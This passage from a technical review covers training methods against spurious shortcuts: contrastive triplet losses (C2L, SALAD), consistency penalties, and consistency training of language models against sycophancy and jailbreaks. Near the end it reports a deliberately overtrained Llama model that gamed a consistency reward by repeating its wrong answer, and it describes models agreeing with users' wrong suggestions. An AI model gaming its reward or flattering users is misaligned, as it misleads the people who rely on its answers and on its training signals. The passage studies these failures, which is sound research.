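A causal word can have less effect on the label when the sentence contains others like it. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), who proposed the most recent method of this kind in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, estimated how much a positive word raises the chance of a positive label in Kindle book reviews. The increase was 0.547 when the rest of the sentence held as many positive words as negative ones, but only 0.239 when it held three more positive words than negative ones. This is also a weakness of C2L's check, because replacing "excellent" in a sentence that also contains "marvelous" will often leave all four labels positive.

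Cheng and colleagues therefore rank words by two other quantities. Let $p_1$ be the probability of a positive label with the word present and $p_0$ the probability without it. The probability of necessity is the chance that a positive text would turn negative without the word. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a negative text would turn positive with it. If the word never pushes a text towards "negative", these are

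$$PN = 1 - \frac{p_0}{p_1}, \qquad PS = 1 - \frac{1 - p_1}{1 - p_0}.$$

Suppose "excellent" is the only positive word in a sentence, with $p_1 = 0.95$ and $p_0 = 0.5$. The ordinary effect is 0.45, necessity is 0.47 and sufficiency is 0.90. If the sentence also contains "marvelous", we might have $p_1 = 0.98$ and $p_0 = 0.9$. The effect and necessity then both fall to about 0.08, but sufficiency is still 0.80. Nearly all the benefit of the new ranking in sentences with several positive words must therefore come from sufficiency.

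The method treats the top fifth of the candidate words as causal. Like C2L, it masks causal words to make the negative example and spurious words to make the positive, but its loss has no margin. The printed loss uses cosine similarity where the method needs a distance, so minimizing it as written would pull the negative closer to the original and push the positive away.

Across the six transfers, this method improved on cross-entropy by 2.4 points for BERT, 1.7 for RoBERTa and 1.8 for ALBERT, another small encoder. Cheng and colleagues didn't compare it with C2L or SALAD, and they didn't test their word ranking without the contrastive loss. They note that negation breaks the assumption behind the formulas, since "excellent" after "not" points to the opposite label.

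### How SALAD builds its triplets

*SALAD* replaces C2L's search for individual words with a rule about parts of speech. The researchers removed every word of one part of speech, such as all the verbs, from the training texts and measured how much the accuracy of a classifier trained on intact texts fell. The drop exceeded a threshold for verbs, nouns, adjectives and adverbs on the IMDb reviews and NLI, but only for verbs, nouns and adjectives on detecting sexist sentences. The method treats all other parts of speech, including determiners, pronouns and number words, as irrelevant to the label.

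SALAD creates the positive by copying the text and replacing a few randomly chosen words of the irrelevant types with an unknown-word token. It replaces eight words in each IMDb review and one in each NLI or sexism example, and chooses the words again in every epoch.

Because the rule averages over all texts, it can miss words that matter in only a few. If number words appeared in one text out of twenty, removing them could lower accuracy by at most 5 points, even if they always decided the label. The threshold is 0.1 in the paper's main text and 1% in its appendix, so it is unclear whether a 5-point drop would exceed it. In the earlier example of children eating pizza, "two" is a real reason for the label, yet SALAD could blank it out and still train the encoder to treat the pair as unchanged.

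The rule also keeps many shortcut words from being masked. The paper's example is a model that associates "Spielberg" with positive reviews, but the positive never masks "Spielberg" because it is a noun. Nor does it mask "horror" or the adjective "romantic". A triplet loss acts directly only on what differs within the triplet, so it does little about these words. Some shortcuts are minor words, though. According to Cheng and colleagues, "and" correlates more strongly with positive sentiment in IMDb reviews than "excellent" does, and SALAD's positives can weaken that link.

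SALAD generates the negative with GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model. The prompt contains the current label and a list of the text's words of the relevant types, with instructions to change a few of these words so that the label flips and to keep the rest as far as possible. For NLI, SALAD generates only edits that switch between entailment and contradiction, leaving out neutral.

The wording of the prompt strongly affected how much of the original text the edits kept. When the prompt asked only for a negative sentence, the edited reviews shared 55% of their words with the originals. With the final prompt, they shared 87%, compared with 93% for the human edits.

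One review calls a film "Long, boring, blasphemous" and says the writer was glad to see the ending credits. The human editor kept "Long" and changed "glad" to "sad". The language model changed "Long" to "Short" and had the writer happy to see the "beginning credits". Its edit flips the label but also changes the film's length and which credits the writer was happy to see, so the triplet loss would treat these changes as reasons for the label too. No person or second model checks the labels of these edits, and the effect of wrong labels depends on the loss.

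### A margin on the batch average

The *SALAD* loss follows C2L's, but the printed version has the sum over texts inside the maximum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[d(x_i, x_i^+) - d(x_i, x_i^-)\right] + \alpha\right), \qquad \mathcal{L} = (1 - \lambda)\mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{CL}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of texts, in practice the batch size. C2L uses one positive and one negative per text and applies the margin to each text separately, whereas SALAD applies it only to the average over the batch.

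The triplet from the first example has distances of 0.3 and 0.5, and a second triplet has distances of 0.2 and 2.4. With a separate margin of 1 for each triplet, the losses are 0.8 and 0, and their mean is 0.4. If the margin is instead applied to the average difference, the differences of −0.2 and −2.2 have a mean of −1.2, and the loss is zero. Because the second triplet lowers the mean, the first gets no correction, although its negative is almost as close to the anchor as its positive.

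If the second negative were at a distance of 1.4 instead, the average would be −0.7 and the loss 0.3. The loss would then push both negatives away equally, even though the second already meets the margin. With separate margins, it would push only the first. So averaging turns the push on or off for the whole batch at once, and an encoder can bring the loss to zero by moving easy negatives very far away. Averaging may also limit the damage from a mislabelled negative, since the loss stops pushing that text away once the other negatives are far enough away.

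This matters because SALAD weights the triplet loss heavily, with a $\lambda$ of 0.9 for the reviews and for NLI, which leaves cross-entropy a weight of 0.1. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, its cross-entropy is 0.22. If the triplet loss is 0.8, the weighted cross-entropy is then only about 3% of the total. The paper uses $\alpha$ both for the margin and for a factor that sets how many words to blank out, but gives a value (0.18) only for the factor.

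### Results with RoBERTa-large

The table shows the sentiment results from *SALAD*, in percent. Each method started from the 1,707 original IMDb reviews, and each score is an average over three random seeds. EDA augments the data by replacing words with synonyms or by randomly inserting, deleting or swapping words, while keeping the label. The last column is the mean of the other six.

| Method | IMDb, original | IMDb, edited | Yelp | SST-2 | FineFood | Tweets | Overall |
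|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.13 | 92.28 | 94.85 | 79.41 | 95.24 | 73.04 | 88.16 |
| C2L | 93.37 | 93.03 | 93.19 | 79.90 | 94.26 | 68.85 | 87.10 |
| EDA | 93.58 | 93.72 | 95.28 | 89.73 | 95.40 | 81.24 | 91.49 |
| CORE edits | 91.73 | 95.15 | 89.70 | 90.10 | 93.06 | 86.77 | 91.09 |
| Human edits | 93.17 | 95.47 | 92.16 | 88.65 | 94.26 | 80.66 | 90.73 |
| SALAD | 93.78 | 95.90 | 94.99 | 92.68 | 95.58 | 85.35 | 93.05 |

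SALAD has the highest overall score, but EDA comes close without label-flipping edits or a pair loss. On the four outside datasets, cross-entropy averaged 85.6%, EDA 90.4% and SALAD 92.2%, so random word edits alone produced almost three quarters of SALAD's gain over cross-entropy. SALAD's lead over EDA comes entirely from SST-2 and the tweets, and the two methods are within 0.3 points of each other on Yelp and FineFood. EDA also scored higher than the human edits on all four outside datasets.

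The comparison probably favours SALAD somewhat. The researchers chose to blank out eight words per review because that number worked best, particularly on the out-of-distribution datasets, and then reported scores on those same datasets. They also tried four prompts and kept the one whose models performed best. The table has no standard deviations, so it is hard to tell how much these choices helped SALAD.

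Sexism detection is a good test of shortcuts because crowd workers had rewritten sexist sentences so that they were no longer sexist. RoBERTa-large trained only on the originals scored 92.69% on original sentences and 49.23% on edited ones. Human edits raised the score on edited sentences the most, to 91.80%, compared with 88.47% for SALAD. On tweets from another source, human edits and SALAD scored almost the same, at 83.11% and 83.38%.

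The paper gives overall scores of 89.47% for human edits and 88.31% for SALAD. The mean of the three human-edit scores is 88.90%, which would halve the gap. Only SALAD's overall score matches the mean of the scores in its row, and the paper does not explain how it computed the others.

On NLI, SALAD reached 79.57% overall, compared with 76.16% for cross-entropy and 75.76% for human edits. Most of the improvement came from the edited SNLI test set, where accuracy rose from 69.90% to 80.91%. On harder versions of the two MNLI test halves, it rose by only 0.8 and 1.0 points. Training on the human edits lowered both MNLI scores, by 1.5 and 2.5 points, so Huang and colleagues' 2020 result also holds for this larger model.

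SALAD also led in the six sentiment transfers, averaging 91.61% compared with 89.92% for EDA. In a test with very few training examples, it scored 91.23%, compared with 90.07% for the human edits. These results all come from RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model. The 2025 method of Cheng and colleagues also uses encoders from 2018 and 2019, so neither paper provides evidence of how these losses affect current language models.

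### Generated data or triplet loss

An ablation in *SALAD* compares ways of generating the edits and the positives. The scores below are averages over the outside sentiment datasets and over the two MNLI sets.

| Edited texts | Positives | Triplet loss | Sentiment | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | none | no | 88.93 | 71.60 |
| Language model | none | no | 89.59 | 68.78 |
| Language model | EDA | yes | 91.45 | 73.84 |
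| Language model | paraphrases | yes | 91.86 | 72.51 |
| Language model | blanked words | yes | 92.15 | 74.49 |

None of these runs trains on both the edits and the positives with cross-entropy alone. The last row adds both the positives and the triplet loss to the second row, so the 2.6-point gain on sentiment could come from either. EDA alone scored 90.4%, and using it for the positives while adding the language-model edits and the triplet loss raised this by a point. No run uses random partners either. The caption also lists GPT-3.5 as the source of the edits, while the rest of the paper lists GPT-4o-mini.

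The MNLI results follow the same pattern as those for gradient supervision and ECF. RoBERTa-large averaged 73.6% after training on unedited examples. Adding the language-model edits as ordinary examples lowered this to 68.8%, and the full method raised it to 74.5%. Most of the gain from the positives and the loss offset the harm from the edits. Some of that harm may come from the lack of neutral edits, which leaves the training set with extra entailments and contradictions.

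An earlier method for NLI does separate the data from the loss. Yang, Hwang and So (2024), in *Relation-based Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Contrastive Learning for Robustifying Natural Language Inference*, generate one sentence pair for each of the three labels from every training example. One way they do this is to copy a sentence, so that premise and hypothesis are identical, then change a noun. With a premise about a musician rehearsing for a concert, changing "musician" to "person" in the hypothesis gives an entailment, "guitarist" gives a neutral pair and "cowboy" gives a contradiction. The contradiction label is doubtful, since a cowboy can be a musician.

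The other way uses T5 to write a new premise or hypothesis for a given label. A classifier then discards any pair for which its confidence in the intended label is below 0.9. The process repeats until more than 95% of the training examples have a full set of three.

The anchor $x$ is the original pair, and the loss compares it with all three generated pairs at once, using a softmax instead of a margin:

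$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(x, x_y)/\tau}}{\sum_{c} e^{s(x, x_c)/\tau}}.$$

Here $x_c$ is the generated pair with label $c$, $y$ is the original's label, $s$ is cosine similarity and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.1. If an entailment has similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 to its generated entailment, neutral and contradiction pairs, the loss is 0.41. Unlike SALAD, the method includes neutral examples. Including them makes more sense here than in a batch loss, because a neutral anchor's positive is a pair built around one of its own sentences rather than an unrelated neutral pair. The encoder trains on this loss for ten epochs before cross-entropy training begins.

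The table gives accuracy in percent. The MNLI column averages the matched and mismatched sets.

| Training | BERT, edited SNLI | BERT, MNLI | RoBERTa, edited SNLI | RoBERTa, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 53.1 | 52.0 | 59.8 | 59.3 |
| Contrastive loss, no generated data | 54.1 | 53.1 | 60.1 | 61.0 |
| Generated data, cross-entropy only | 56.9 | 60.0 | 66.3 | 70.3 |
| Generated data and contrastive loss | 57.8 | 60.8 | 66.6 | 71.1 |

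On MNLI, the generated data raised accuracy by 8 points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. The contrastive loss added about 0.8 points to each, which for BERT is well within the standard deviations of 2 to 3 points. Yang and colleagues correctly stress that the contrastive loss never lowered accuracy, but it accounts for less than a tenth of the total gain on MNLI.

Part of the gain from the data may come from its quantity, because the baseline had only the 1,666 original examples, the other runs had several times as many, and no run used an equally large set of ordinary SNLI examples. Copying sentences may also have helped by producing contradictions in which the two sentences share almost every word, so that a model trained on them can rely less on word overlap as a sign of entailment.

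## Consistency losses for edits that should not change the answer

A triplet loss acts directly on a shortcut only when the positive example changes the shortcut feature. A consistency loss uses only the original and the positive example, which have the same label, and penalizes any difference between the model's outputs for the two. For example, the original might be an unfavourable review of a horror film, and the positive example a copy that turns the film into a romance but keeps the opinion. Because the texts differ in genre but not in opinion, the model can lower the penalty by relying less on genre.

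A consistency loss on label-preserving edits avoids the over-focus that label-flipping pairs can cause. In a film review, the edit leaves the verdict and the remarks about the acting in both texts, so a loss that penalizes different outputs does not push the model to rely more or less on either. But the developer has to know which feature is the shortcut, or find examples that share a label and happen to differ in that feature. The edit must also preserve the label, because otherwise the loss trains the model to ignore a real reason for the label.

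### Four measures of the difference

Let $x'$ be the partner of a text $x$. The model computes a representation $h$, then logits $z$, then probabilities $p$, and a developer can compare the two texts at any of these stages. The main choices are:

- the squared difference of the logits, $\|z(x) - z(x')\|^2$
- the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predicted distributions, $\sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x')}$, which is 0 when they are equal
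- the squared distance between the representations, $\|h(x) - h(x')\|^2$
- the variance of the outputs within a group of examples that belong together

KL divergence and the squared difference of the logits can differ a lot. Suppose there are two labels and changing the genre raises the logit for "positive" by 2. If it rises from 0 to 2, the KL divergence is 0.43. If it rises from 6 to 8, the divergence is 0.003, because both probabilities are close to 1. The squared difference is 4 in both cases. KL divergence therefore hardly penalizes a shortcut in texts that the model classifies confidently, although the same shortcut could determine the prediction for a new text with little other evidence.

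Comparing representations is stricter than comparing outputs. Equal representations give equal outputs, but different representations can too if the last layer ignores the difference. An encoder could also bring the penalty on differences between representations to zero by mapping every text to the same vector. Cross-entropy discourages this, but Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, warn that a large enough weight on the penalty pushes a model towards this solution.

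The variance penalty comes from Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*. They group training images that share a label and an identity, such as several photographs of the same person wearing glasses. With $G$ groups, $n_g$ examples in group $g$ and a mean logit $\bar{z}_g$ in that group, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{g} V_g, \qquad V_g = \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{x \text{ in group } g} \left(z(x) - \bar{z}_g\right)^2.$$

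For a group of two, $V_g$ is a quarter of the squared difference between the logits, so on pairs this measure is the same as the first one except for its weight. An example without a partner forms a group of one and contributes zero, but it still counts towards $G$. If only a tenth of the groups are pairs, the developer needs ten times the weight to match an average over the pairs alone.

### When only some texts have a partner

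Suppose a review's label $y$ is 1 if the review is favourable and −1 if not. Feature $a$ is the verdict the encoder extracts from the review. It matches the label in 80% of reviews because the encoder sometimes misses irony. Feature $b$ is the genre, 1 for romance and −1 for horror. It matches the label in 90% of the training reviews but does not cause it. Among reviews with the same label, the two features are independent.

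The averages of $ay$, $by$ and $ab$ are then 0.6, 0.8 and 0.48. Fitting $w_a a + w_b b$ to the label by least squares means solving

$$w_a + 0.48\,w_b = 0.6, \qquad 0.48\,w_a + w_b = 0.8,$$

which gives weights of 0.28 on the verdict and 0.67 on the genre. Whenever the two disagree, the model goes with the genre. It is right on 90% of reviews like the training data, but on only 10% of reviews from a source where the link between genre and label is reversed.

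Now an editor takes a representative tenth of the reviews and writes a partner for each, with the opposite genre and the same verdict and label. The genre matches the label in 90 of every 100 originals and in one of their ten partners, which makes 91 of 110 texts, or 83%. It is still a better predictor than the verdict, and plain augmentation gives the genre a weight of 0.50 and the verdict 0.41. The model therefore still follows the genre and gets 90% of the reversed reviews wrong.

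With a consistency loss, the number of pairs matters much less. The outputs for a review and its partner differ by $2w_b$, so the average squared difference over the pairs is $4w_b^2$, whether there are ten pairs or a thousand. Adding $\lambda$ times this average to the mean squared error on the originals gives

$$w_b = \frac{0.512}{0.77 + 4\lambda}.$$

The weight on the genre is 0.11 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.013 at $\lambda = 10$, and the weight on the verdict approaches 0.6. The model then gets 80% of reviews right regardless of genre, but its accuracy on reviews like the training data falls by 10 points.

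| Reviews with a partner | Plain augmentation: verdict | Plain augmentation: genre | Strong penalty: verdict | Strong penalty: genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| A tenth | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Half | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0 |
| All | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

The two methods agree once every review has a partner, because the genre then matches the label in exactly half of the texts. Plain augmentation starts to predict from the verdict rather than the genre when more than one review in seven has a partner.

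The agreement also depends on how the editor sets each partner's genre. If every review had a partner with a random genre instead of the opposite one, plain augmentation would leave a weight of 0.27 on the genre. If the partners' genres followed the same 90% pattern as the originals', the weight would be 0.67, the same as with no partners. A strong penalty would remove the weight in both cases, because it needs only some of the pairs to differ in genre.

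Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove a result of this kind for logistic regression. They assume that the shortcuts affect the input linearly, that there are at least as many grouped examples as shortcut dimensions, and that the penalty is infinitely strong. As the sample grows, the model trained with the penalty reaches the lowest possible worst-case loss under arbitrarily large changes in the shortcuts, while the model trained without it has infinite loss. But any nonzero weight on a shortcut gives an infinite loss if the shortcut can change without limit, so the theorem doesn't distinguish a weight of 0.001 from one of 0.50. For small changes, they show that the penalty's weight should grow with the size of the change the developer expects.

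They tested the method on images, using a second test set in which the shortcut's link to the label was reversed. The table gives error rates in percent for a small convolutional network. "Grouped images" is the number of images beyond the first in each group.

| Task and shortcut | Grouped images | Familiar test, no penalty | Familiar test, penalty | Reversed test, no penalty | Reversed test, penalty |
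|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses or not; image quality | 5,000 of 20,000 | 2 | 13 | 65 | 28 |
| Adult or child stick figure; movement | 50 of 20,000 | 3 | 4 | 41 | 9 |
| Man or woman; glasses | 500 of 16,982 | 2 | 6 | 39 | 24 |
| Horse or elephant; colour | 250 of 1,850 | 24 | 30 | 52 | 30 |

Fifty pairs among 20,000 stick figures were enough to cut the error from 41% to 9%. The penalty raised the error on familiar images in every row, as in the worked example.

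In the first row, each group consists of different photographs of the same person that vary in pose, lighting and quality. When the researchers instead paired 5,000 photographs with copies that differed only in quality, the error on the reversed test set fell from 28% to 13%. Adding these copies as ordinary training examples left the error at about 65%. The researchers had drawn the copies' quality from the same distribution as the other photographs of people with glasses, so the copies did not weaken the link between quality and label.

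In the task of telling men from women, penalizing the variance among all images with the same label, instead of among images of the same person, did not lower the error on the reversed test set. The gain therefore came from knowing which images showed the same person, not from regularization in general. It also helped to have groups from both classes, since the error with the penalty rose from 24% to 36% when all 500 grouped images showed men.

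### When every example has a copy

The worked example suggests that a consistency loss has less to offer when every text has a partner. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, found that it can still help, for a different reason. They study linear regression with $d$ features, $N$ originals and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, where every original has the same number of copies. The edits change features that span $d_{aug}$ dimensions and do not affect the expected label. With an infinitely strong consistency penalty, the expected error is

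$$\frac{(d - d_{aug})\,\sigma^2}{N},$$

and with plain augmentation it is

$$\frac{(d - d_{aug} + d')\,\sigma^2}{N},$$

where $d'$ is between 0 and $d_{aug}$. The penalty forbids the model to use the edited features at all, so it has fewer weights to estimate. Plain augmentation can still use them to fit some of the noise in the labels.

In one of their simulations, with 30 features, 50 originals and noise of variance 1, edits that change 25 features give an error of 0.1 with the penalty and between 0.1 and 0.6 without it. The value of $d'$ depends on the edits. If an edit reverses a feature's sign, as with the reversed genres, the original and the copy cancel and the feature adds nothing to $d'$. If an edit doubles the feature, the feature adds about 0.9 when the features are uncorrelated.

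The advantage in this theorem shrinks as data accumulate, since both errors fall in proportion to $1/N$. The advantage in the example with few partners does not shrink, because more reviews with the same 90% pattern do not change the weight on the genre. The theorem also assumes that the true relation is exactly linear, and it applies to error on the training inputs and their copies, not on unfamiliar data.

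Yang and colleagues then compared the methods on 10,000 labelled images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with seven altered copies of each. Plain augmentation reached 69.40% accuracy. The consistency loss reached 70.56% with a weight of 5, but only 68.63% with a weight of 1 and 68.65% with a weight of 20, so its advantage depended on tuning the weight. With the weight fixed at 10, the consistency loss beat plain augmentation by 2.1 points with one copy per image and by 1.0 with fifteen, which fits the idea that plain augmentation catches up as the number of copies grows. When the researchers applied ten random transformations in a row, plain augmentation was 0.7 points better. They attribute this to transformations that changed what the image showed.

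Wang and colleagues compared six kinds of penalty, also on images. They trained on originals and one altered version of each, such as a rotation by 60 degrees, and tested on a range of alterations. They counted an image as correct only if the model classified every version correctly. The table gives this worst-case accuracy, in percent, on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes.

| Alteration | No copies | Plain augmentation | Squared difference | KL divergence | Cosine similarity |
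|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 38.3 | 76.5 | 79.4 | 75.6 | 76.8 |
| Rotation | 15.3 | 49.0 | 51.1 | 46.6 | 47.0 |
| Contrast | 54.5 | 77.7 | 83.4 | 79.5 | 80.7 |

The copies gave most of the improvement, 23 to 38 points, and penalizing the squared difference of the logits added 2 to 6 more. That penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 4.3 points for texture and 3.0 for rotation, and raised it by 1.7 for contrast. KL divergence did worse than plain augmentation on two of the three alterations. Penalties on the probabilities, or on the layer before the logits, did much worse than penalties on the logits. The comparison slightly favours the penalties, because the researchers tried eight weights for each and reported the one with the best worst-case accuracy, while plain augmentation had no weight to tune.

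Wang and colleagues also derive a bound on the worst-case error. It is the training error, plus a term for the model's complexity, plus the sum over the training set of the absolute difference between the model's outputs for each example and for its worst altered version. Because these differences are summed, not averaged, 10,000 examples with an average difference of 0.001 add 10 to the bound, although no error rate can exceed 1. One of the assumptions, as printed, requires the model to give the correct label a probability of at least 1. The bound gives a reason to make outputs consistent, but it is little help in estimating how much a real model gains from consistency.

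These experiments used image classifiers from before 2023. They test the principle well because a program can rotate an image or change its quality without changing anything else, while it is harder to edit one feature of a text without changing others.

### Training language models to ignore parts of a prompt

Language models that answer questions also take shortcuts, such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. When a user writes "I think the answer is B", the model becomes more likely to answer B, even if it would have chosen A without the remark. The prompts with and without the remark form a label-preserving pair, and a program can generate any number of such pairs.

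Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo on pairs of this kind. They collected the model's answers to 10,000 clean prompts, half of them with step-by-step reasoning. They then added to each prompt a remark suggesting a randomly chosen answer, and used ordinary cross-entropy to train the model to give its earlier answer to the altered prompt. Because the training targets are the model's own answers, the method doesn't need labels for the correct ones.

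There is no separate pair loss here, but the training target carries the pairing signal. Let $p_0$ be the model before training and $p_\theta$ the model during it. Averaged over sampled answers $r$, the cross-entropy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim p_0(\cdot \mid x)}\left[-\log p_\theta(r \mid x')\right] = \mathrm{KL}\left(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\right) + H\left(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\right),$$

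where $H$ is the entropy of the original answers, which training can't change. Bias-augmented consistency training is therefore a KL consistency loss with one side frozen. Because that side stays fixed, the model can't lower the loss by giving the same answer to everything.

The researchers measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it toward that answer. They trained only on prompts with suggested answers and tested on other question sets, with eight further kinds of bias. The control was a model fine-tuned on its own answers to clean prompts. The figures are percentages, averaged over eight fine-tuning runs for each trained model.

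| Bias in the prompt | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| An earlier example has a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| A black square marks the right answers in the examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
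| Average of the eight untrained biases | 43 | 38 | 27 |

On the untrained biases, the control produced 5 of the 16 points of improvement, so about a third of the effect came from further fine-tuning on the model's own answers. The other 11 points are good evidence that training on the pairs helped, because the training data contained none of these biases. The black squares are a shortcut in the strict sense.

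The method did not work for bias caused by the order of the options. Chua and colleagues suggest this may be because the prompt contains no text for the model to learn to ignore. More varied edits worked better, as they did for label-flipping pairs. Training with many paraphrases of the suggestion removed 37% of the bias on the untrained kinds, compared with 20% for a single wording.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested this method on newer models from Google, four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared it with a penalty on the model's activations, the internal vectors it computes for each token at each layer. With $h_{t,l}$ for the activation at token $t$ and layer $l$, the penalty is

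$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left\|h^{\theta}_{t,l}(x') - h^{\theta_0}_{t,l}(x)\right\|^2,$$

where $\theta_0$ marks the original model, whose activations stay fixed as the target. The two prompts have different lengths, so the average covers only the tokens at the end that both share. Training on all token positions was unstable.

Before training, the researchers tested whether matching activations would help a model resist misleading suggestions. They ran Gemma 2 2B on prompts containing such a suggestion and overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompt. The model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without overwriting. Overwriting only one layer gave 65%, so they applied the training penalty to every layer.

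The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally, without lowering accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Output training raised MMLU accuracy in the two largest Gemma models by about two standard errors. It also worked better against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as a role-play, so that the model fulfils it. This may be because the activation penalty covers only the shared tokens at the end of the prompt, so it applies to fewer tokens when a jailbreak adds text there.

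Irpan and colleagues describe training prompts in which the user prefers a wrong answer, and their test prompts also suggest wrong answers. A model could therefore do well on their sycophancy test by learning to avoid whatever the user suggests, without being consistent. Chua and colleagues guarded against this in training by suggesting random answers, some of them correct.

### Double counterfactual consistency

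The methods so far need someone to write the altered prompt. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the model write it, in a procedure called double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, changes the question and answers the new version, then undoes the change and answers again. In one example, a shop sells 40 televisions, of which a quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analog and the rest are OLED. The model answers that 25 are OLED. It then supposes that a promotion sells five more smart TVs with the total unchanged, and answers 20. Finally, it cancels the promotion and gets 25 again.

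The score is 1 if the first and third answers agree and 0 otherwise. It does not include the middle answer, although a wrong middle answer may lead to a wrong third. The first and third questions are meant to form a label-preserving pair, which the model creates through two edits that may each change the answer. Faulty edits can result in a score of 0. In a problem about counting toys, the model answered 14, then 22, then 16, because its third question restored the total number of toys but also changed the number of stuffed animals.

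Lin and colleagues use the score to measure a model's reasoning, to reject answers and sample again until the first and third answers agree, and to reward the model in reinforcement learning. They tested six openly available models with up to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. Reaching agreement took 3.97 attempts on average.

Both rejection sampling and the reward clearly improved most models' accuracy on two altered versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the reward slightly ahead. One version adds irrelevant information, and the other adds a condition that changes the answer. On altered programming questions, only the Llama models improved and the others got worse. On the standard GSM8K problems, the two methods gave little or no improvement over showing the model two worked examples.

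The comparison leaves out an important baseline: asking the same question several times and keeping an answer that recurs, which can improve accuracy without a counterfactual step. Lin and colleagues use agreement between two answers to the same question when they evaluate the score as a measurement, but not when they test whether it improves accuracy. The gains could therefore come partly from agreement between samples, and it is unclear how much the changed question adds.

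### Consistent wrong answers

A consistency loss rewards matching answers, whether or not they are correct. This matters less in a classifier, because cross-entropy on the true labels corrects wrong answers and the consistency penalty extends the correction to the other version of the text, but the language-model methods above have no true labels. If a model answers 70% of clean questions correctly and 50% of those with a misleading hint, perfect consistency raises the second figure to 70% but leaves the other 30% wrong in both versions. The model also stops benefiting from helpful hints. Similarly, a model that fulfils a harmful request when a user makes it openly would learn to fulfil the disguised version too, unless the developer removes such cases from the training data.

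Lin and colleagues give an example from a small Llama model that they deliberately trained for longer than usual. In the question, Randolph is five years older than Sydney, who is 50, and will reveal his age only if he is at least 63 years older than her. Otherwise, the answer is 0. The model incorrectly treats 55 as at least 63 and answers 55. In the third step, it restates its change to the question instead of undoing it and answers 55 again, so it receives the full reward.

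Irpan and colleagues accept that the training strengthens a model's existing good behaviour and teaches no new behaviour. They see an advantage in using the model's current answers, because fixed training data can come from a weaker model or reflect outdated guidelines. In their experiments, training on answers written by GPT-3.5-Turbo gave worse results than training on the model's own answers for every model, apart from one tie on sycophancy. The stable MMLU scores suggest that the method did not spread errors to ordinary questions, but they can't show whether it made existing errors harder to correct later.

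Chua and colleagues defend the method for its effect on explanations rather than accuracy. If a model reasons the same way with and without a hint, someone reading its reasoning can better predict what it will do on similar questions, even when it is wrong. Training without correct answers also reduces errors that are hard for a human grader to catch. On MMLU, the share of responses whose reasoning was logically valid but biased fell from 27.2% to 15.1%. This is a good argument for using the method on questions nobody can grade, though nobody can tell how often the clean answers to those questions are wrong.

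For double counterfactual consistency, Lin and colleagues recommend stopping training early, before the model learns that repeating its first answer earns the reward. But without correct answers, a developer can't directly tell when to stop. Lin and colleagues also suggest generating the three steps separately, so that the model can't see its first answer when it gives the third. That would prevent copying, but a model that takes 55 to be at least 63 could easily make the same mistake both times.

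## How much of the robustness gain comes from the pairing

Papers on pair losses usually compare them with plain augmentation. A pair loss needs each edit in the same batch as its original, so this comparison changes both the batches and the loss and can't show which raised accuracy. Qiu and colleagues varied the two separately in an ablation of PairCFR, their contrastive method.

### Shuffled and paired batches, with and without the contrastive term

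The PairCFR paper trains each model on the human edits in four ways, combining shuffled or paired batches with either cross-entropy alone or cross-entropy plus the contrastive term. Shuffled batches with cross-entropy alone are plain augmentation, and paired batches with the contrastive term are the PairCFR method.

The contrastive term groups the texts in a batch by label and doesn't use information about which text was edited from which. Pairing can affect it only by changing which texts share a batch. In a shuffled batch of 16 from the 3,414 reviews, the chance that a review's partner is also present is 15/3,413, or 0.4%. In a shuffled batch of 30 from the 8,330 sentence pairs, the chance that any of a text's four relatives is present is about 1.4%. In a shuffled run, the term therefore works as it would on a dataset without pairs, and any gain comes from the labels. The gain from pairing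 is the further improvement when the same loss is used with paired batches.

BERT's average out-of-distribution accuracy on sentiment was 85.42% after training on originals only, 86.34% with shuffled edits added, 87.16% with the contrastive term added to the shuffled batches, and 87.66% with the contrastive term and paired batches. Of the total gain of 2.25 points, the edited texts added 0.93, the contrastive term 0.81 and the pairing 0.51. On natural language inference (NLI), the four accuracies were 52.41%, 52.69%, 54.15% and 55.59%, so the edits added only 0.28 points, while the contrastive term and the pairing added about 1.45 each.

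The next table gives accuracy in percent for all four models, averaged over the four outside sentiment sets or the five outside NLI sets.

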